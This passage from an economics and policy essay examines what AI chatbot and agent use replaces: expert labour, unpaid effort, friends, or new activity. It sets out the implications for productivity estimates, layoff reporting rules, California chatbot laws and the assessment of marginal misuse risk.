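| Tasks a friend would have helped with | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks nobody would have done | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| **Apparent time saving** | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| **Paid hours lost** | 5 | 30 | 2.5 |
| **Fees lost from measured output** | $600 | $3,600 | $300 |
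| **Unpaid time saved** | 50 hours | 25 hours | 5 hours |
| **Gain to users and friends** | $2,775 | $4,575 | $2,025 |
| **The same gain minus experts' lost fees** | $2,175 | $975 | $1,725 |

Experts lose twelve times as many paid hours in the second column as in the third, although a record of the conversations would look the same in both. Even in the second column, they lose only 30 hours, because an expert needs less than half as long as an amateur. A forecaster who counted the whole apparent saving as lost expert work would overestimate the loss by a factor of more than three in the second column and by a factor of 40 in the third.

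The fees may not disappear from GDP permanently. Clients who save $60 will probably spend it on something else, and the experts may find other work. Until they do, the second column has the largest gain for users and the smallest gain overall. The results in the third column depend heavily on what the new tasks are worth. If the average gain from a new task is $5 instead of $15, users and friends gain $1,325 instead of $2,025.

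At work, the time saved in the second row would be paid time, so an employer can use it to produce more or stop paying for it.

### Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% a year

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is a prominent attempt to turn apparent time savings into a figure for the whole US economy. Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations from the consumer service and estimated how long each task would have taken "a competent professional" without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

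The researchers then matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and weighted each task by its share of the nation's wages. They measured the gain on a task as the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. If AI cuts a task from ten hours to two, the gain is

ln(10 / 2) ≈ 1.61

and if that task accounts for 10% of all wages, it adds about 0.16 to the total, or 1.6% a year over ten years. Anthropic's total came to 1.8% a year, which would double the growth in labour productivity since 2019. With an average saving of 80%, AI would have to speed up tasks that account for about 11% of wages.

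The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models stay as they were in 2025. Anthropic therefore calls it an exercise rather than a prediction.

It also assumes that a professional would otherwise have done each task, which affects the $55 figure most directly. With the mixed split above, 100 conversations would replace about $550 of professional labour instead of $5,500.

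The effect on the 1.8% is less direct, because the weights come from work that people already do for pay, so a thousand requests for fan fiction don't add a thousand saved tasks. But the conversations determine how much faster each task gets, and many of them come from people outside the occupation. Suppose tax preparers spend ten hours a week advising clients, and most conversations matched to that task come from people like the illustrator. Under the method's assumption, preparers will give the same advice in two hours. But they may get harder questions, on which Claude saves less time. Or their clients may stop calling, and preparers would lose the hours and the fees without becoming more productive.

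Claude's time estimates are another weak point. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as developers did, but it overestimated how long the short ones took. That would exaggerate the savings on quick questions. Claude also has no data on how long users spend checking or correcting its work after the conversation ends.

In January 2026 Anthropic revisited the estimate. Discounting each saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task cut the gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for the API. Allowing for bottlenecks as well cut it to 0.8 for chat and 0.6 for the API, since a teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still has to teach them. If workers can instead shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain is 2.2 to 2.6 points before any discount for failures.

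The less prominent choice of which tasks to count matters even more. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of a million conversations, and chose that threshold because it reproduced the original estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would raise the estimate to roughly 5 points, but 15 conversations in a million are very weak evidence that AI will speed up a task for everyone who does it for a living.

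None of these revisions adjusts for what people would have done without Claude. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it estimates how much of each job Claude can do. It thinks AI probably replaces typing by data entry clerks, but a conversation matched to the teaching task of lecturing may not shorten any lecture.

### Value that GDP leaves out

Outside work, the largest effect in the mixed split is on unpaid time. Iscenko and colleagues estimated what saving this time might be worth across the United States. Americans spend an average of 17.8 hours a week on household tasks that they could pay someone else to do. The researchers assumed that AI saves between 0.5% and 5% of that time and valued it at $12.02 an hour, a wage the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses for household work.

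At 0.5%, the saving is 5.3 minutes a week, or about $56 a year per adult and $14.9 billion nationally. At 5%, it is 53 minutes a week, or about $149 billion nationally. The study's summary says that saving half an hour a week could be worth about $100 billion, but the same calculation gives about $84 billion.

The tenfold range comes entirely from the assumed percentages, since nobody has measured how much household time AI saves. Much of the 17.8 hours is physical work such as cooking and cleaning, which a chatbot can help plan but can't do. The average also includes people who don't use AI, so if half of adults use it, each user would have to save about an hour and three-quarters a week to reach the upper figure. On the other hand, $12.02 is a low value for time spent on tax or legal questions.

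Another approach is to ask people what they would have to be paid to go without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each person a random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month, and used the answers to estimate how many would refuse at each price. The average user wanted $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

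The average of $124.50 is far above the median of about $11. About 12% of people refused even $500, and they account for $60 of the average if each is counted as wanting exactly $500. Some of them may want much more, which would make the total too low. But the offers were hypothetical, so some people may have refused amounts they would accept if the money were real. The total has changed little since March. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but a slightly lower value per user.

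A major advantage of this method is that nobody has to guess what users would do without AI. A person who could easily search the web instead should accept a small payment to give up AI, while someone with no other source of help should ask for more. In principle, the payment equals the user's gain over their best alternative. It leaves out effects on other people, such as the expert who loses a fee or the friend who no longer has to help.

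The $149 billion and the $172 billion overlap, so adding them would count some benefits twice. Suppose a chatbot saves a woman twenty minutes a week on household tasks, and she would want $40 to give it up for a month. At $12.02 an hour, the time she saves is worth about $17 a month. Her $40 already includes that $17, along with the value she gets from using the chatbot for fun or for her job. Iscenko and colleagues cite the $172 billion only as a rough check on their own range.

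Adding the whole consumer surplus to a GDP forecast would be wrong too. Almost half of the people surveyed also use AI for work, and some of them may value it because it helps them earn more. GDP already includes those extra earnings.

### How well firms have predicted their use of AI

Forecasts can also draw on firms' own expectations. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), tests the accuracy of these expectations by comparing the share of US businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did use it six months later. The predictions were within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries, according to the BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

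An error of two percentage points is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but large when few do. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a while. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. One close match is weak evidence that firms have learned to predict their own use, particularly since the Census Bureau had recently changed the question.

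Knowing how many firms will use AI also isn't enough to predict how it will affect them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Where automating labour was a stronger motive, labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly relative to other industries, but those industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other businesses. This may mean that AI replaced outside suppliers before it replaced employees. Productivity grew relatively faster where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services.

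All of this predates chatbots, and industry averages can hide what individual firms achieved. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, an earlier paper by the same economists, Highfill and Samuels, also found that results depended on when they assumed AI had become widespread. Still, this record is a reason to doubt the executives who expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% in three years. Firms have a short and mixed record of predicting whether they will use AI in six months, and a weaker record of getting the outcome they wanted from it.

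### Agents that finish the job

A chatbot that explains how to do a task leaves the user to do it. An agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, can take over much more of the task, so it competes more directly with people paid to do it.

Suppose a patient can dispute a hospital bill in three hours with a chatbot's advice. A professional would charge $150 and need half an hour of the patient's time, and an AI agent would charge $10 and need 15 minutes.

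| Value of an hour | With a chatbot | With a professional | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $90 | $165 | $17.50 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $35 |

The patient whose time is worth $100 an hour would hire the professional over a good chatbot, but would choose a good agent over the professional. For the other patient, the agent replaces two and three-quarter hours of their own effort. Patients who expect to recover only $50 would not dispute the bill with a chatbot, but might with an agent. Better agents should therefore both replace more expert labour and create more new activity. Which of these grows faster depends on how many people are in each of these situations.

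People already delegate more to agents than to chatbots. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of messages, while the median session in Claude Code contained one instruction. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy came from people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of tasks, and the rest came from differences in the kinds of output they requested.

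Anthropic may be an early example of where this leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Over the same period, junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Staff can start an agent on a task that would never have justified hiring anyone, so six agent hours don't represent six hours of work that people would otherwise have done. The company also produced more code per person and more sales per salesperson. Human attention has become the limit, because even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

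### What would show a shift early

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic economist Anton Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities improve, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity. All three could rise quickly whichever of the four alternatives AI mostly replaces. To detect whether AI is increasingly replacing paid experts, forecasters need to watch where people stop paying them.

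Spending on outside services is probably the best early indicator, because a firm can drop a contractor faster than an employee. In November 2026 Anthropic published *Working with AI* (unrelated to the Microsoft study with the same title), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that nine of the companies had cut outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work. A rise in the share of companies cutting outsourcing, together with falling revenue at firms that supply these services, would be a warning.

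Two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query the data themselves. These are customers describing their own plans to a company that sells them AI, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But they show why redundancy figures would be a late indicator of AI's effect on jobs.

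For households, the most useful figure is the share of people who say AI saved them from buying a service. It was 27% in Anthropic's survey of regular Claude users, and repeating the survey with the same questions would show whether it is rising. Asking how much people saved would be better still, as would tracking client numbers at tax preparers and law firms that serve the public. If AI is replacing experts, those numbers should fall most among better-off clients and for simple services. If people are mostly saving their own effort, time-use surveys should show less time spent on household paperwork, and client numbers should change little.

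More conversations, higher exposure scores, more agent hours and wider adoption by firms wouldn't show a shift, even though they sound alarming, because they are all compatible with any of the three splits.

### Should we expect large job losses?

The best argument for expecting job losses is that today's mix of what AI replaces reflects today's tools. People do most of a task themselves when AI can only advise them, but they won't need to when it can finish the task. Anthropic warns that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor". In that case, growing demand might not create new jobs. For example, a tax office could lower its fees and attract more clients, but that wouldn't keep its preparers busy if an AI agent could serve the extra clients too.

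*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility alongside milder ones. In its extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work by 2030 and creates essentially no new jobs to replace those it takes. The economy then grows by 15% a year, while unemployment rises well above the level of a typical recession, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

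AI seems to have replaced little paid work so far, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of large job losses. Much of its use saves people's own effort or adds something new, most firms report no effect on employment, and someone still has to check what agents produce. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Even in a middle scenario, where AI can do half of all knowledge work and growth doubles, Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* puts unemployment within its historical range. But that range includes severe recessions, and knowledge workers' wages stall in this scenario.

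The researchers attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so we can't tell from them which to expect. The two cases differ in whether AI will be able to finish most tasks without help, and whether the extra demand it creates will still need people. The present mix of uses is poor evidence about either, but it does show that growth in AI use alone is a weak reason to predict mass unemployment. On the mixed split, doubling the number of tasks raises the loss of paid work from 5 hours to 10. If the number of tasks stays the same but the share taken from experts rises from 10% to 60%, the loss reaches 30 hours.

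Over the next year or two, firms seem more likely to hire fewer junior staff and give contractors less work than to make mass redundancies, because they already report cuts in those two areas. Longer-term forecasts based on how rarely AI replaces experts today could quickly become outdated if agents improve as fast as their developers expect.

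## What each pattern implies for oversight

A regulator who misjudges what AI replaces may write a rule that fails to prevent the harm or adds to it. Suppose a state banned chatbots from answering questions about tenants' rights. Going by the earlier invented quiz, the ban would leave people better informed if enough of them asked a housing adviser instead, and worse informed if too many guessed.

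### Licences, liability and checks at work

When AI replaces a paid expert, the main danger for the client is a mistake the expert would have avoided. States normally guard against such mistakes through licensing. They let only people with approved training sell certain services, and can bar them from practising if they do the work badly. But these rules apply to whoever sells the service. A patient who skips a doctor's visit on a chatbot's advice deals with no licensed person, and the doctor never hears about it.

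Lawmakers can extend the idea from people to products, as one clause of a California law on children's chatbots does. From July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device. This protects a girl who, without the chatbot, would have told a nurse about her chest pains. But if she would have told nobody, the rule could harm her unless the chatbot persuades her to see someone.

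Liability applies after a mistake, and courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. If the illustrator pays a $400 penalty because of a wrong answer about the rent, the court would ask whether a careful answer from the same chatbot would have prevented it. The court needn't work out whether the illustrator would otherwise have phoned a preparer or guessed, so liability is useful when nobody knows what AI replaced. But a company can protect itself by refusing to answer as well as by answering carefully. Refusals would do little harm to people who can afford a preparer but might take away the only help others had.

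At work, more than one company may be responsible. In an interview for *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says courts are letting claims against software vendors go forward, as in a case against Workday, but employers still answer for the outcome. Holding employers responsible seems right, because they know the task and can arrange for someone to check the result.

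California now requires such a check when employers rely mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Senate Bill (SB) 947, signed on 30 September, bars employers from relying solely on these systems for such decisions and requires a person to corroborate any decision based mainly on one, using relevant supporting information. The supporting information matters because workers already use most AI output with light edits or none, so a signature alone would be little evidence that someone had checked the decision.

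### Answers people used to look up

If the user would otherwise have searched the web, no professional has lost a client, and licensing would do little to help. The main harms are wrong answers and answers that steer people towards whatever earns somebody money. Users can't easily spot either, but outside testers can ask several tools the same questions and check the replies. Which? did this with popular AI search tools and found they can give inaccurate, unclear and risky advice. A regulator would also need to know how often a web search misleads people, for comparison. In the trial on political issues, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching.

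Steering is harder to detect than error, because a steered answer can be accurate. Suppose a chatbot recommends a good £60 bicycle lock over an equally good £40 one because the maker pays for the recommendation. If 300 people who would have bought the cheaper lock follow the recommendation, they spend an extra £6,000 in total without reading a false statement. A search engine can favour advertisers too, but it shows several results, so the cheaper lock may still be on the page.

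Many users suspect that AI recommendations are biased. In the Which? survey, 47% of people who used AI search tools trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, but only 30% thought the tools were independent or unbiased to that extent. Suspicious users still can't tell which recommendations somebody paid for, so a labelling rule would help.

California's new law restricts how operators advertise to children. Operators must label ads and can't target them using personal information from a child's conversations, although they can use an interest in a product that the child expresses in the same session. Adults get these protections only if the operator applies them to everyone instead of determining users' ages.

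People who use a chatbot instead of searching online aren't directly replacing an expert, but a search often leads to one. If a chatbot reassures a man with a cough and he doesn't see a doctor, no doctor asks about the weight loss he hadn't thought to mention. Regulators could require health chatbots to ask about common warning signs before they reassure anyone. If the extra questions take 30 seconds, asking 10,000 people takes about 83 hours of their time, worth $2,500 at $30 an hour, which is a small cost if it catches even one serious illness.

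### Chatbots in place of friends

When someone turns to a chatbot instead of friends for help, the friends can't tell whether the chatbot is the reason they no longer get calls. The chatbot's operator can see how often and how long the person talks to it, so laws on dependence and flattery mostly put duties on operators.

California's SB 243 governs companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet people's social needs. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. The law firm ZwillGen explains that operators must also remind minors to take a break after every three hours of continuous use. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses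 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a broader bill to restrict children's access to AI companions (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Less than a year later, on 10 September 2026, he signed the much stricter SB 1119. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

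Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards users the operator knows are minors, including the break reminders, but keeps the suicide protocol for everyone. Its main new duties start on 1 July 2027. The deletion seems to take effect on 1 January, like most new Californian laws, so the old protections for minors may lapse six months before the new ones begin.

The new default settings limit a child to one hour of chatbot conversation at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from flattering the child excessively, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

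The rules on flattery and reliance address the harm better than the time limits do. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so a two-hour limit would have made little difference. Those participants were adults, and some children probably talk for much longer. But the limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child can switch to another company's. Being cut off may help a child who would otherwise have phoned a friend, but it may not help one who would have told nobody.

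The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records industry objections that the bill was too prescriptive and costly for start-ups, though OpenAI supported it. A better criticism of the final law is that the public may not find out whether it works. Independent auditors will check whether operators comply, but the state attorney general can request their reports only for cause and must keep them confidential. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters (2026), would have required an annual public report on the audits.

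### More cases, papers and applications to read

When people use AI to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, the people who have to read the results notice first. Courts, employers and conferences can charge for submissions, limit them or require people to disclose how they used AI.

A fee can make senders take the reader's time into account. In the earlier example, each complaint to the council takes $5 of a resident's time and $15 of an officer's, and a justified complaint is worth $100. A resident who weighs only the $5 will complain if the chance of being right is above 5%. With a $15 fee, the resident will complain only if

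chance of being right × $100 > $5 + $15

so the chance has to be above 20%, the level at which a complaint is worth everyone's time. If the council refunds the fee for justified complaints, a fee of $18.75 has the same effect, because someone with a 20% chance of being right expects to lose 80% of it.

Filing fees are less effective at discouraging weak cases if people misjudge their chances, and AI may make a weak case look strong. Fees also deter people who can't afford them. Federal courts waive the filing fee for about a third of plaintiffs without lawyers, so raising it would mostly affect the rest, who also account for most of the growth in filings.

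Limits on submissions per person suit contests for a fixed number of places. If every graduate can apply for only five of ten jobs instead of all ten, employers still fill every job and read half as many applications. The case for a limit is weaker for research papers, because a sixth paper by the same author may be worth reading. It is weaker still for lawsuits, because a person evicted twice in one year may have two good cases.

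A rule requiring people to disclose AI use is hard to enforce and doesn't identify bad submissions, because a careful plaintiff may use AI to correct grammar while a careless one may copy false citations from a website. Courts would do better to make everyone confirm that they have opened each case they cite, which a clerk can spot-check.

Employers also use AI to read applications, and some reject candidates before a person has read their applications. Giella reports that a Connecticut law in force since October requires companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. This disclosure could help someone challenge an unfair rejection, but it won't reduce the number of applications.

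### Making employers report AI layoffs

Several American laws and bills would require employers to report layoffs caused by AI. One of these laws, California's SB 951, adds to the notice employers must already give 60 days before a mass layoff, relocation or closure. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), employers must include which job functions AI or other automation will take over, if automation caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part". The state's employment department will publish quarterly summaries. Giella gives the start date as July 2027.

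The law leaves the existing thresholds unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*). The employer must have at least 75 employees, and a layoff must affect at least 50 within 30 days (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 951*, 2026). The June version that the committee analysed also counted contractors who had worked for the employer for at least six months of the past year, and it required a notice when a firm permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. Legislators dropped the hiring notice, and the final law builds on rules that cover employees.

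A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is broader in one respect. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, as well as on hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the bill in November 2025. *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), from Congressman Steven Horsford's office, presents a House version from June. Congress has passed neither version, and both will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

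The table shows what each measure would probably catch.

| What happens | California's law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A large insurer lays off 60 clerks in one month because AI does their work | Yes | Yes |
| The insurer stops replacing clerks who leave | No | Yes, as unfilled positions |
| The insurer drops 60 freelance translators | No | Probably not |
| A tax office with eight staff closes because clients ask chatbots | No | No |
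| People search the web less, ask friends less or take on new projects | No | No |

These reports would therefore cover only part of the expert labour that AI replaces and none of the other three patterns. Even a national chain of tax offices might not report layoffs caused by clients switching to chatbots, because the chain itself would not have automated any work.

New York has the longest experience with such reports and has learned very little from them. It added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and Giella reports that no employer has cited AI in a notice in the year since. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts across the United States in 2026 that employers attributed to AI, 21% of all announced cuts. Employers may be giving investors and the state different explanations. In a survey cited by the Assembly committee, 59% of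 hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining cuts or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

Layoff notices can still help the workers who receive them by showing which of their skills the employer no longer needs. They would measure what AI replaces much better if they also covered unfilled jobs and spending on contractors.

### The same question applied to misuse

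People who assess dangerous uses of AI also need a counterfactual. Marginal risk is the harm an AI system makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 swindlers want to send convincing fake bank letters. Without AI, 100 manage it, by paying a writer or copying a real letter. With AI, 150 do. If each sends ten letters either way, AI adds 500 letters, although it may have written all 1,500. If AI also lets each of the 150 send 40 letters, the total is 6,000, and AI has added 5,000.

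How much a chatbot adds to the risk of crime also depends on what it replaces. Repeating what anyone can find in a minute adds little, but replacing a skilled accomplice may add a lot, because an accomplice costs money, may refuse and may go to the police. The risk also grows if AI leads people to attempt crimes they would otherwise have thought too difficult.

Assessors can measure this by giving one group of people the AI system and another group their usual tools. Tests of the model alone can overstate what people achieve with it, as in the medical trial. The gap may shrink for agents, which don't depend on a person to carry out each step.

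The main dispute is over which existing tools a new model should be compared with. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last, every release looks almost harmless, but after ten releases an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1^10). A developer deciding whether to withhold one model should compare it with what people can already use, since those tools will remain available either way. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added altogether should compare current AI with the tools available before chatbots.

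### Rare disasters and everyday use

One objection is that oversight should prioritize severe harms, however rare they are and whatever most AI use replaces. Suppose AI brings $50 billion a year in everyday benefits and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, twice the benefits, even if every ordinary conversation only saves someone a web search.

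The objection is correct that data on ordinary use can't show that rare misuse is under control. Google's data leave out rare requests, so the most dangerous ones could be missing. When a legislature or a company's safety team has to choose, preventing a catastrophe should take priority.

But what would happen without AI still matters, because the one-in-a-thousand chance has to be the chance that AI adds. If AI adds only one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $1 billion. Many of the rules also don't compete, because different people apply them. Testing a powerful model before release is a job for its developer and specialist evaluators. Medical boards and courts would be dealing with everyday use anyway, and a catastrophe wouldn't become less likely if a medical board ignored chatbots.

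Knowing what most users would otherwise do can also improve rules that exist because of rare harms. Adam's Law is a response to a teenager's death, but it applies to millions of children who are in no such danger. Those children lose almost nothing from its crisis referrals but more from its time limits, particularly if they have nobody else to ask.

### Data that would settle the mix

AI companies and statistical agencies could survey users at modest cost to find out what AI replaces. If about 10% of conversations replace a paid expert, a random sample of 3,500 answers would estimate that share to within one percentage point, provided people answer accurately and those who reply are typical.

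AI companies could collect and publish:

- answers from randomly chosen users, straight after a conversation, about what they would have done without any AI tool, with paid help, their own effort, a friend and nothing as options, and more than one answer allowed;
- follow-up answers a week later about whether they saw a professional, spoke to a friend or finished the task;
- results from giving a new feature to a random half of users first, including how both groups' spending on services and time with friends changed;
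- the same figures for business accounts and paid API traffic, which current records mostly leave out.

Statistical agencies could add:

- yearly time-use surveys that record when people use AI and what for;
- a question to households about services they stopped buying because of AI, and how much they used to spend on them;
- a question to firms about contractors they dropped and jobs they left unfilled, whether or not anyone was laid off;
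- client numbers and fees at small tax, legal and medical practices, including those that close.

People can misjudge what they would have done, so the random delays are the best check on the survey answers. If 10% of users say a feature saved them from hiring someone, the half who have to wait for it should hire more people than the half who get it right away. California has an early chance to ask firms some of these questions, because SB 951 requires its employment department to report on AI's effects on hiring by 1 January 2028.
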